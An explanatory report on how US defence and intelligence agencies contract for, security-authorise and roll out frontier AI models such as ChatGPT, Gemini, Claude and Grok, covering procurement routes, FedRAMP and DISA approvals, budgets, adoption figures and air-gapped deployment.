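# How defence and intelligence agencies buy, approve and use frontier AI

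## What does it take for a defence or intelligence agency to use a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The best known are those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want them for the same routine work as any large office (summarising, drafting, searching and writing code), and also for sifting intelligence and planning operations. A few private companies build these models and governments mostly do not, so an agency has to buy access, decide whether the model is safe enough for a secure network, and then get its own people to use it. The fullest public record of this process comes from the United States, especially its Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025.

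### The parties

The buyer is usually a single Pentagon office with a job to do, called the "mission owner." The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) buys AI and spreads its use across the department. Since August 2025 it has reported to the department's research and engineering chief, according to a news report on a George Washington University site. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs much of the department's network and decides which commercial cloud services may hold its data. The intelligence community, meaning the CIA, the NSA and the other US intelligence agencies, has its own approved clouds for material classified above Secret.

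The sellers are the companies that train the models, the cloud firms that own the servers, and integrators such as Palantir, which build other firms' models into the software an agency uses. One firm can have several of these roles. Google, for example, trains Gemini and also runs a cloud. Announcements tend not to distinguish between the roles. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (May 2026) covers deals with eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, described two of them, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as infrastructure companies in an interview quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

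If company A's software runs on company B's cloud in company C's data centre, all three must meet the requirements in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), the Pentagon's security guide for cloud suppliers. The company that holds the contract is responsible for ensuring that they do.

### The networks

The US government separates its networks by classification. At a conference in September 2026, James Mazol, a deputy to Michael, listed an unclassified network, one for Secret, one for Top Secret, and the special access programmes, which restrict particular projects to a list of named people (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). The Pentagon also has impact levels, its grades for how sensitive the data in a cloud system may be.

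| Where the data sits | What it may hold | Impact level |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud, over the internet | Public and low-sensitivity information | 2 |
| NIPRNet, the unclassified network | Unclassified information that agencies must still protect; at level 5, also unclassified national security systems | 4 and 5 |
| SIPRNet, the Secret network | Information up to Secret | 6 |
| JWICS, the Top Secret network | Information up to Top Secret | None in DISA's guides; informally "7" |
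| Special access programmes | Projects open only to named people | None in DISA's guides; informally "7" |

The numbering has gaps because DISA once had six levels and dropped 1 and 3, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* explains. An early version of the guide had a section on what lay beyond level 6, but DISA removed it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. The Pentagon's May 2026 release nonetheless uses the term "Level 7".

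DISA's approval of a model for the unclassified network does not cover its use on the Secret network. DISA approves a specific service, not the company that provides it. At level 6, which covers Secret data, the entire infrastructure must be separate from everything else the provider runs, and users reach it over private connections. Someone therefore has to build a second copy of the service on different machines, have that copy assessed separately, and transfer each new version of the model to it.

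Deploying a model on networks classified above Secret means repeating the work under different rules. Microsoft needed 18 months to get OpenAI's GPT-4 into its Top Secret cloud, which is air-gapped (physically cut off from the public internet), according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy*. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the CDAO to make sure that suppliers can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. The separate networks are a major obstacle to meeting that target.

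Approval for classified use doesn't carry over to unclassified use either. Claude was already in use on classified networks within Palantir's Maven software, but it never became available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's department-wide portal for unclassified work.

### One request, from purchase to use

Suppose an analyst at a US military headquarters receives forty Secret reports every morning and wants a model to summarise them in one page. Pasting them into a chatbot at home could be a crime. The Pentagon has cleared its own portal, GenAI.mil, only up to level 5, so using it for Secret reports would be a security breach. The analyst needs a model on SIPRNet, the military's network for Secret information.

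Some office has to have bought the model, perhaps through an other transaction agreement, a type of contract outside the standard federal purchasing rules. Under DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the buyer and supplier must agree on who secures what, who owns the data, and what happens if secret material spills into the wrong system. They can also disagree about what the model may be used for. Anthropic wanted terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that this dispute kept Claude off GenAI.mil. If a similar dispute blocks the contract for the model the analyst wants, the request can go no further.

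Security approval comes next, and it has two halves. A Pentagon organisation sponsors the service, and an accredited outside assessor checks it against FedRAMP (the government's general cloud standard) plus a layer of military requirements. DISA's own assessors then weigh the risk, and a DISA official grants or refuses a provisional authorisation. That only makes the service eligible. The official answerable for the analyst's own system must still accept the risk of putting these particular reports into it, and that formal decision is the authorisation to operate. (Where DISA has issued an authorisation for the whole department, other offices can rely on it.)

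Frontier models get extra scrutiny. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defence official described the preparation for GenAI.mil as "arduous". DISA builds the environment while the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get into it or the model could get out of it. A request can fail at this stage because nobody will sponsor the service or because the official who has to sign is unwilling to.

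An agency also needs enough computing power. The model has to run on a Secret network, on hardware that no commercial customer shares, and computing power is short everywhere. "We don't have the capacity," Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, told the conference at which Mazol spoke, adding that industry doesn't have it either. Stanley wants the department to pick models of the right size for each job. A shortage might mean that analysts have to queue for the model at nine in the morning, or that they get a smaller and weaker model than the one they have read about.

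An approved, running model can still be nearly useless if it isn't connected to the analyst's data. The buying office has to register the service's network traffic, get approval for the connection and arrange for a cyber-defence team to monitor it. These steps give the analyst only a chat window. The forty reports are stored elsewhere, in a database or an inbox, and the analyst has to copy them across by hand unless someone connects the model to them.

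Such gaps can last for months, even on unclassified systems. Nine months after GenAI.mil opened, an official complained to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the portal had no API (the interface through which other software calls a model) and could not work inside an email inbox. The official said that using Claude at home took 20 minutes for work that took four hours on government systems. This is one anonymous person's estimate and may overstate the difference, but the complaint about missing links is specific. The Department of War did add one link in June 2026, when it began feeding data from GAMECHANGER, its search engine for policy documents, into GenAI.mil. An integrator has a head start in building these links because its software already handles the agency's data, which is probably a large part of why Claude reached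 classified networks through Palantir.

Analysts have to learn what the tool is good for and what they are allowed to do with it. The Pentagon offers its staff free live and on-demand training for each model on GenAI.mil, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Michael said that so few staff used AI before the portal opened because "the rules were unclear" (DefenseScoop, 2026). An analyst who doesn't know whether a machine-written summary may go into a finished briefing will leave it out. Without training, an analyst may make the worse mistake of not noticing that the summary has dropped the word "unconfirmed".

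Finally, staff have to make a habit of using the model. Hegseth wrote to the whole workforce in December 2025 that everyone should log in, learn the tool and use it every day. One official who spoke to Vincent goes further and refuses to look at any work that has not been through AI at least once. Orders like these can get people to log in, but whether analysts are still using the model three months later depends on whether it saves them time. If checking a summary against forty reports takes as long as reading them, analysts will go back to reading the reports.

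### Signed, approved, logged in, in use

News reports about military AI often don't distinguish between a signed contract, an approved model, a person with an account and a person who uses the model regularly, even though these are very different.

Breaking Defense described the AI of the companies in the eight agreements of May 2026 as now approved for levels 6 and 7. The article also said that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts, and that the Pentagon had given no date for when anyone could use the models. In late September, Mazol still described the spread of frontier models to the Secret and Top Secret networks as something to come, although ChatGPT and Grok (xAI's model) were by then running in one system on those networks, Maven.

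It is less clear when Grok became available on GenAI.mil. In February, Breaking Defense (2026) listed it among the models on the portal and said it had arrived on 22 December. Nextgov, writing on the day ChatGPT launched on the portal, reported only an agreement signed around December, with no formal deployment since. The Pentagon launched Grok there on 31 August 2026.

ChatGPT also took more than a year to get from contract to first ordinary user, even on the unclassified network, where approval is easiest. OpenAI signed a pilot contract with the Pentagon in 2025, with a ceiling of $200 million (Chomsky, *U.S. Department of War's GenAI.mil reaches one million users*). In February 2026 the company announced that ChatGPT was coming to the GenAI.mil portal (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), and work began on a version fit for sensitive unclassified data. In June an OpenAI official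 expected it to open in early July, but it opened on 31 August.

Access, meaning that a person can open the tool, also differs from uptake, the extent to which staff use it in their work. GenAI.mil is open to more than 3 million people, of whom 1.7 million had used it by the end of August 2026. MeriTalk gives that figure as unique users since launch, so it includes anyone who logged in only once. In a spoken estimate, Mazol put the number who use it "pretty much every day" at about half a million, roughly one in six of those with access.

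Officials do not always distinguish between these counts. In June Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, when the department's own count of everyone who had ever tried the portal was about 1.6 million. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone who had tried the portal was using it daily. In the same week as Mazol's talk, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* a figure higher than Mazol's total for the entire period since the platform launched. Perhaps the two officials were counting different things. A figure for military "users" means little unless its source defines the term.

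### From building to buying, 2017 to 2025

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which applied image recognition to drone footage. For some years afterwards, the department mostly built or commissioned AI tools like this for one task at a time, rather than buying chatbots. This followed an older pattern. Forecast International cites GPS and drones as technologies that were developed largely through US military research before they had civilian uses.

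After ChatGPT's public release in late 2022, the best general-purpose models belonged to companies that sold to everybody. At first, government engineers at the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere built what Mazol calls "homebrew, bespoke models". SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* reports that several AI platforms were available at various classification levels before GenAI.mil existed. These early tools reached few people. Mazol and Michael both say about 80,000 staff were using generative AI, but Mazol dates the figure to the start of the second Trump administration in January 2025 and Michael dates it to December 2025.

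During 2025 the department switched to buying frontier models. It signed a pilot contract with OpenAI in June and similar deals with Anthropic, Google and xAI within about a month. On 9 December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil with a single model, Google's Gemini. Two months later the Air Force was already phasing out its older AI systems.

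## How do agencies buy frontier AI?

A US agency can buy a frontier model in five main ways. It can make a standard federal purchase, negotiate an other transaction agreement, order the model through a cloud contract it already has, get it as part of an integrator's software, or use a discount the government has negotiated for all its agencies. The routes differ a lot in speed, and the faster ones usually leave outsiders with less to inspect.

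### The standard contract

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook that sets out each stage. Officials define what they need, survey the market and publish a request for bids. They score the bids and negotiate a price, and a contracting officer signs the contract. Officials then monitor the supplier's work until the contract ends. A losing bidder can protest, which often freezes the work for up to 100 days.

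Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that a contract can take two years to award and that the approval process alone can take up to a year. They said that at that pace, agencies are no longer buying innovation (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026).

An agency can buy faster by ordering from a contract that another office has already negotiated, such as the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of approved vendors and prices. But it must then accept that contract's terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a generative AI tool for disaster planning this way to meet its deadlines, and found that it could not make the vendor test the tool after the award.

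Congress loosened defence purchasing rules in its annual defence act for fiscal 2026. A mid-level competition official can now approve contracts of up to $100 million without competition, up from $10 million, according to JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA*. Under the act, a company that wins a "commercial solutions opening", a broad call for commercial products, can also receive the later production contract without competing again, according to Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026). That option used to cover only "innovative" commercial products and now covers all of them, though officials still have to justify each award (the wording is in Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*).

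### The other transaction agreement

Congress first allowed other transaction agreements, which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, in 1989. At first only DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could use them, and only for research. Congress later extended them to the whole department and to prototypes and production. The government and the company start from what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate everything, including who owns the intellectual property. This suits an AI company that doesn't want to build a special accounting system for one customer. In an April 2025 executive order, the current administration told the Pentagon to prefer commercial products and other transactions, as MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) recounts.

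The rules for prototypes are in section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. A "prototype" need not be a machine. The definition includes a business process and a pilot of commercial technology for defence purposes, which is how a chatbot qualifies. At least one of four conditions must also hold:

- A nontraditional defence contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part in the project.
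- Every significant participant outside the government is a small business or a nontraditional defence contractor.
- At least a third of the cost comes from outside the federal government.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

AI companies can easily meet the first condition. "Nontraditional" means, roughly, that a firm has not done defence work under the government's full cost-accounting rules in the past year. Even large firms can usually avoid those rules if they sell commercial products. GAO's 2025 report lists Microsoft as a nontraditional contractor, with $1.7 billion from other transactions over four years.

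The size of the deal determines who has to approve it. If the Pentagon expects a prototype to cost between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must state in writing that the agreement meets the conditions and is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, a more senior official must make the decision and give the defence committees in Congress 30 days' notice.

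The greatest attraction for a supplier is that a small prototype project can lead to a very large production contract without another competition. The Pentagon can award that contract directly if it chose the company through a competition and the company completed the prototype successfully, even if the original call for proposals never mentioned a production contract. The department judges whether the prototype succeeded. For production deals above $100 million, a senior official must notify Congress, but only has to do so when the contract is awarded.

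The government gives up several checks in return for the speed. Standard contracts include clauses that can let officials see the supplier's costs. In an other transaction, the official has to identify and negotiate each protection. Agreements that pay more than $5 million must let GAO examine the records, but a company that has given no government body audit access in the previous year is exempt. The head of the contracting office can also waive the clause after notifying Congress. The public sees less too, because other transactions do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main spending website, as Poulson points out in an article on OpenAI's work for US Cyber Command.

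The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through these agreements in fiscal 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, but GAO found that the department does not know how many prototypes led to production. GAO also looked at 18 weapon systems that began under such agreements. Ten of them planned to switch to standard contracts for production because officials wanted a clearer view of costs and less risk of overpaying. This is fairly strong evidence that the missing checks matter, since these officials had chosen the flexible agreements themselves.

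### Four agreements with a $200 million ceiling

The Pentagon used this route for its first agreements with the frontier AI companies. On 14 July 2025, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI had signed a month earlier. The Pentagon had committed about 1% of the combined $800 million ceiling, though a headline such as Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* makes it sound as if the full amount would be spent.

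A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement as it stands. The government is bound only by the obligation, which is the sum it has legally committed. Each of the four agreements started with an obligation of $1,999,998, or just under $8 million in total.

The contract records on HigherGov, a site that collects contract data, show nothing close to $200 million for any of the four companies. OpenAI's record (*HQ08832590012*) runs to 31 March 2026. By then the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar. The records for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and Google (*HQ08832590013*) stop in August 2025, so they would not show any later money. The fourth record (*HQ08832590015*) lists a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC, which is presumably xAI's contracting entity, since the Pentagon announced four awards and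 the other three are accounted for. Money may also have reached these companies through other contracts.

A contract's ceiling is a poor guide to how much money an agency has committed. In October 2025 Cyber Command signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $3.5 million, for training on an AI platform, and committed the whole sum, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. That is more than the committed money on record for OpenAI's much more publicised agreement, which has a $200 million ceiling.

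The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, which the outlet sued to obtain. For an initial payment of about $2 million each, the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". They also agreed to brief officials on where their technology was heading, forecast its risks and take part in tabletop exercises. In return, they could also receive test data for military tasks and briefings on the department's missions and plans. For a company that wants to sell to the military for years, this information and the chance of a production contract were probably worth more than the initial payment.

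Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected in particular to the risk forecasts. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that independent assessors should do the work. The contracts, though, rest on the assumption that the companies understand the next generation of models better than anyone else. If both points are true, the Pentagon needs the companies' forecasts and someone outside the companies to check them.

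The agreements then grew by amendment. OpenAI accepted an expanded version on 6 February 2026, and another on 27 February that allowed its models onto classified networks, as The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports. Google likewise called its classified deal an amendment to its existing contract, in a Reuters story carried by Rappler. The Pentagon therefore moved from unclassified pilots to classified deployment with at least two companies without starting a new purchase. (The dispute over what the amended terms should allow is a separate matter, and it led to Anthropic's exclusion.)

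Splitting the work into four agreements also kept each one below $500 million, the threshold above which Congress must receive advance notice. A single $800 million agreement would have exceeded it. The reason for the split may be innocent, since buying from four rivals requires four agreements.

### Through a cloud contract

The companies that own the large data centres where frontier models run often sell access to the models too. An agency with a cloud contract can order a model much as it orders storage. An office writes a task order describing what it needs, chooses from the provider's services at the right classification level, and pays for what it uses. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models this way, and Washington Technology reported that Microsoft's version won approval at the highest classification level months before OpenAI received its own Pentagon award.

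Buying AI through an existing cloud contract is quick because the competition has already taken place. But the agency can only buy the models its cloud provider hosts, and because its contract is with that provider, it may have little direct say over the model developer. This route also requires a cloud contract to be in place first, and the Pentagon's attempt to buy cloud services is a well-known case of delay.

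In July 2018 the Pentagon asked for bids on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a single cloud for the whole department, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Only one company would win, which gave the losers a strong reason to fight. Oracle challenged the terms before the Pentagon had picked a winner. The Pentagon chose Microsoft in October 2019, and Amazon sued the next month, arguing that President Trump's hostility to Amazon had tainted the decision. A judge halted the work in February 2020. The Pentagon reviewed the bids, chose Microsoft again, and was still in court when it cancelled the contract in July 2021, saying its needs had changed.

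In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded the replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to four companies instead of one. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for individual orders under a shared ceiling of $9 billion. The awards came more than four years after the first request for bids on the original contract. OpenAI had released ChatGPT one week earlier, and demand for AI computing was beginning to climb.

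Slow rules explain only part of JEDI's delay, since the Pentagon picked a winner within about 15 months. The larger delay came from putting ten years of business into one award, which made it worthwhile for any losing bidder to sue. Splitting the work among several suppliers leaves less at stake in each award, and the department has mostly done this with AI.

### Through an integrator

An agency may get a frontier model without signing a contract with the company that built it. The agency buys software from an integrator, the integrator makes its own deal with the model company, and the model arrives as a feature of a system that staff already use. Claude spread through the Pentagon this way. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) explains that Anthropic agreed to combine its models with the software of Palantir, which already had approval for classified work.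 This agreement was separate from the $200 million pilot.

In its July 2025 announcement, the CDAO described a similar arrangement for general use. Military headquarters could use several companies' models through an Army workspace run on software from Ask Sage, and other staff could use models built into the department's data platforms, including Maven.

Buying through an integrator suits an agency in a hurry well, because the contract, the security approval and the links to the agency's data may already exist. The weakness is that the agency also depends on the model's developer, with which it has no contract. It may not know what share of its bill pays for the model. If the model has to be removed, the integrator must rebuild whatever relied on it.

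### Government-wide discounts

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys common goods for the whole government. Under a programme called OneGov, which began in April 2025, it negotiates one price with a software company, and any agency can order at that price through the Federal Supply Schedule. The AI companies competed to charge almost nothing. In August, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could buy ChatGPT for $1 each, and Anthropic and Google made their own deals that month. In September, GSA added xAI's Grok at 42 cents per organisation.

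Prices like these don't cover the cost of running the models. Vendors often use them to get staff used to a product before charging full price, and agencies have reason to worry about this. Pricing is changing with the first renewals. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes a new multi-year offer that drops the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and takes 50% off the price of usage. Under this offer, agencies pay nothing for accounts, but their bills rise with use. At the normal fee, accounts for the roughly 3 million people with access to GenAI.mil would cost about $540 million a year, before usage charges.

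Defence agencies can also use the Schedule, and the CDAO said in 2025 that it was working with GSA to pool the government's buying power. But a discount does not make the model available on military networks, and agencies still have to negotiate any special terms they need for sensitive data.

### The eight agreements of May 2026

By early 2026 the Pentagon was using only one of the four companies' models, Claude, in its classified work, and it was in open conflict with Claude's developer, Anthropic. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks. Three of them, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which owns xAI), build leading models. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly supply the cloud. Nvidia designs the chips that most AI runs on and also publishes models. Reflection is a start-up.

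Emil Michael explained the move as a way to diversify supply, telling CNBC that it is "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. The department wanted both proprietary models and open ones, whose files it can run itself. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the move "long overdue" and said that staff who can compare several models on the same task also learn faster where each one goes wrong.

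The purchasing side of these agreements, however, is opaque. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a letter to Hegseth (Warren, 2026) that the department had told Congress almost nothing about the contracts except that they permit "lawful operational use". She asked for the full texts and the criteria the Pentagon used to choose the companies, and asked whether talks with any other company had failed.

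Warren's most pointed questions were about Reflection, because it had not yet released a model to the public. She asked what qualified the company, and whether any official had been in contact with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives about the award. Her letter offers no evidence of such contact. A buyer who wants American open models might sensibly sign early with a company that plans to make them. Publishing the criteria is the usual way to show that such a choice was sensible, but Warren was still asking for them in July.

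The eight companies include all four holders of the 2022 cloud contract. The Pentagon could already order from these four, so the new agreements may add less for them than for Reflection. The announcement presented all eight companies in the same way, so it is hard to tell how much of the business was new.

### Thirteen purchases at four agencies

The GAO study of April 2026 examined 13 AI purchases: four each at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. Auditors read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible. They also interviewed officials at the Commerce Department, and grouped the complaints common to all five agencies into six categories.

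| Difficulty | Example from the GAO study |
|---|---|
| Too few technical experts | Veterans Affairs officials struggled to write good criteria for choosing between bids |
| Rights over data and intellectual property | FEMA could not share a model's damage assessments with federal and state partners because it had not obtained the rights |
| Slow purchasing methods | The Army's usual pattern of five years' development followed by maintenance does not suit AI |
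| Vague requirements and contract terms | The standard security wording at Veterans Affairs did not protect veterans' data well enough |
| Testing before and after purchase | No universal tests for AI products exist |
| Unclear prices and total cost | Government buyers often count the cost of training a model and overlook the infrastructure needed to run it, according to Army officials |

The auditors picked the 13 purchases for variety, so they do not represent federal AI buying as a whole. Many also involve older kinds of AI, such as image recognition, and the contracts predate the July 2025 awards. The study is therefore better evidence about government buyers' habits than about frontier models in particular. There is little reason to think those habits changed in a few months.

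The Army's XM-30, a planned infantry combat vehicle, shows how expensive AI licences can become. The Army wanted AI to help crews find targets, and received proposals for subscription software at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Across the fleet, licence fees would have exceeded $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army, which was used to buying a vehicle once and then maintaining it, refused and looked for a cheaper arrangement. Courtney (2026) writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the Army tends to buy AI as a component of a vehicle or weapon, through the office in charge of that platform, so the purchase follows the platform's plan rather than the needs of the software.

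The study also covers another military case, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's part of Maven, which uses AI to pick out possible targets in imagery for people to assess. The Pentagon wanted results quickly, so it first funded the work without properly written requirements. It then found it could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries because the contracts did not define a good delivery. Officials later added performance measures to follow-on contracts, and gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones. They also held a two-day meeting on data rights, after which they still wanted more training.

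Maven's officials learned from their mistakes, but other offices had no reliable way to hear about those mistakes. None of the four agencies required staff to record lessons from AI purchases. Veterans Affairs retired a suicide-prevention tool in 2023 because it did not improve enough on what the department already had. The department recorded no lessons, although it was buying other tools for the same purpose. In 2022 the Pentagon promised a kit of standard contract clauses and test criteria, and it was reportedly still working on the kit in September 2025. GAO recommended that all four agencies start collecting lessons, and they agreed.

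### A budget planned two years ahead

An agency also needs money that is approved for the type of purchase and available in the year it buys. The military services start planning a budget about two years before the fiscal year it covers. The Pentagon's leadership reviews their plans, the president sends a request to Congress, and Congress votes, often late. If the vote is late, agencies usually run on a stopgap funding law that holds spending near the previous year's level and generally forbids new programmes.

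The July 2025 agreements drew on research money for fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024. On the usual schedule, planners would have started on that budget around autumn 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. They could not have included a budget line then for agreements with four frontier AI companies, one of which, xAI, did not yet exist.

The two timetables can coexist because a budget line has to specify a purpose but not a product. An office with money for AI prototypes can decide late which model to prototype. The 2025 agreements also help because they have a high spending ceiling and a tiny first payment, so the Pentagon can add funds as they become available without negotiating a new agreement. Congress can also provide money outside the normal budget cycle. In 2025 it passed a special spending act that included about $1.7 billion for AI across the government.

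Buying a service, as agencies did in most of the contracts in the GAO study, solves another part of the problem. The supplier provides its current model and replaces it when a better one comes out, so the contract doesn't become outdated when the model does. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models encourages agencies to buy services, because the January 2026 memorandum makes the target a main criterion for choosing suppliers.

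The cost of frontier AI is still hard to predict. Under usage pricing, an office that underestimates how much its staff will use a model can run short of money halfway through the year, and moving large sums from another part of the defence budget requires the consent of congressional committees. GSA officials told GAO that new versions of a model often cost much more than old ones, so GSA tests whether the improvement is worth the price. One senior GSA official compared the AI market to search engines in the early 2000s and warned agencies against committing to a company that could fade as AltaVista did. Planners have to guess usage and prices two years before a fiscal year starts, when they may not know which company will supply the AI.

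## How does a commercial model get approved for military networks?

After an agency signs a contract for a model, officials still have to decide that it is safe to run. A commercial model normally needs three approvals before military staff can use it, each granted by a different official: a civilian certification for the cloud service, a provisional authorisation from the Pentagon, and an authorisation to operate for the particular system it will be part of. Each office can reuse the previous one's evidence but may reach a different conclusion.

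### The civilian certification

The White House budget office set up FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, in 2011 so that cloud suppliers would not have to prove their security from scratch to every agency. GSA now runs it, and the Pentagon has a seat on the board that helps set its requirements, according to GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026).

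On the older route, a supplier writes long documents about its security and an independent assessor checks them. In March 2025 GSA announced a newer route called 20x, which relies more on automated measurements of how the service is running. OpenAI (2026) says that for ChatGPT it had to supply evidence for a set of "Key Security Indicators", a statement of which parts of the service the assessment covered, and a list of the customer's security duties.

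FedRAMP approval took more than a year on average in mid-2024, according to GSA (2025). By August 2025, the agency estimated about five weeks (Nextgov/FCW, *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year*, 2025). The two figures may not measure the same thing, because FedRAMP (2025) reported cutting only its "final review" to under 30 days, and a supplier can spend months preparing before that review starts.

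FedRAMP (2025) also published criteria in August 2025 for faster approval of chatbots. A supplier had to show demand from at least five large agencies or have the backing of the government's council of chief information officers, and it had to be able to meet the security requirements within two months. ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the list, and OpenAI planned to get the Low grade by early November. FedRAMP's marketplace listing gives 9 January 2026 as the certification date, which suggests a delay of about two months. OpenAI announced the Moderate grade in late April. The listing shows only one agency authorisation, so certification alone had not brought in many agencies.

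FedRAMP rewrote its rules in June 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that FedRAMP now grades services into classes A to D and calls its approval a "certification" to avoid confusion with an authorisation to operate. Suppliers must report every quarter on weaknesses, incidents and planned changes. For a serious incident in the highest class, they must send a first warning within 15 minutes.

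The new rules on changes matter most for AI, because suppliers replace their models so often. A supplier must first classify each significant change itself:

- A routine, recurring change needs no notice.
- An "adaptive" change, which adds no substantial risk, needs a notice within 10 business days after the supplier finishes it.
- A "transformative" change, which adds risks that need a thorough assessment, needs a notice 30 business days before the supplier starts.

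Thirty business days is about six weeks, longer than the 30 calendar days the Pentagon allows for deploying a new model. A supplier that classified its new model as a transformative change could therefore meet the Pentagon's target only by giving notice before the public release. That gives suppliers a reason to classify a new model as an adaptive change, even if it can do things the old one could not.

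### The Pentagon's provisional authorisation

DISA builds on the civilian evidence when it decides whether to grant a provisional authorisation. It works from a file that describes the system's defences, gives the assessor's test results, and lists known weaknesses with a plan for fixing each one. The approval is provisional because DISA judges the service in general, before any office has decided what to put into it.

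The civilian certification of ChatGPT could not simply carry over to GenAI.mil because the Pentagon was getting a different installation. A defence official told Nextgov that sensitive unclassified data "cannot be on a commercial model", so engineers built ChatGPT Mil in a separate environment. A former official who had worked on such tests said this involves finding the computing power, keeping track of users and their different security conditions, compiling the data the model will use, and anticipating what people will ask of it. Little of this is strictly security testing, but assessors can't finish their work until the environment exists.

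One supplier's authorisation can also build on another's. Palantir's draws directly on the one Amazon Web Services holds for the underlying cloud, according to the summary of an interview with a Palantir employee in theCUBE's *AWS Summit DC 2026* (2026). A new supplier that runs its software on an approved cloud has less to prove than one that brings its own servers.

### The authorisation to operate

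The official responsible for the system that will use the model makes the last decision, which can also be the slowest. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said in mid-2026 that the process can take as long as two years, by which time the software is out of date, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. In a blog post about an Army software platform, AWS says the full process takes 12 months, but programmes on the platform can skip most of it by inheriting the platform's authorisation.

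An official may have good reasons not to accept another office's approval. The other office may have approved an earlier version, or connected it to fewer databases, or used it for less sensitive work. A model that is safe for drafting travel forms may not be safe once it can read a command's entire document store. A worse reason is that an official who signs will probably be blamed for a leak and is unlikely to get much credit for saving colleagues six months.

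Recent rules encourage officials to accept each other's work. The preview text of FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) bars agencies from adding security requirements to a certified service unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a "demonstrable need". The Pentagon is also testing AI agents that write the compliance documents. This should reduce delays caused by writing them, but it doesn't shorten the tests, and someone still has to check that the documents match the real system.

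### Running a model without the internet

A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A public chatbot's weights sit in a data centre belonging to the developer or its cloud partner, and users' text travels there over the internet. An air-gapped network has no internet connection, so engineers put a copy of the weights, and the software that runs them, on servers inside the isolated data centre. Prompts and answers then stay on that network.

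Model updates have to enter the network without creating a way for data to leave it. For each new version, engineers typically package the model outside the network, scan it for malicious code, and bring it in on physical media or through a one-way link. They then install it on the network's hardware, check that it works, and get approval for the change.

A developer has less oversight of its model on an air-gapped network than on a public service, where it can spot abuse as it happens, study the requests that make the model fail, and change a filter for every user within hours. Filters can still run behind an air gap, but the developer learns what they caught only if the agency tells it or its own cleared staff work on the system. It also can't withdraw a faulty version remotely, so if it finds a dangerous flaw, it has to ask the agency to act and wait for the replacement to go through.

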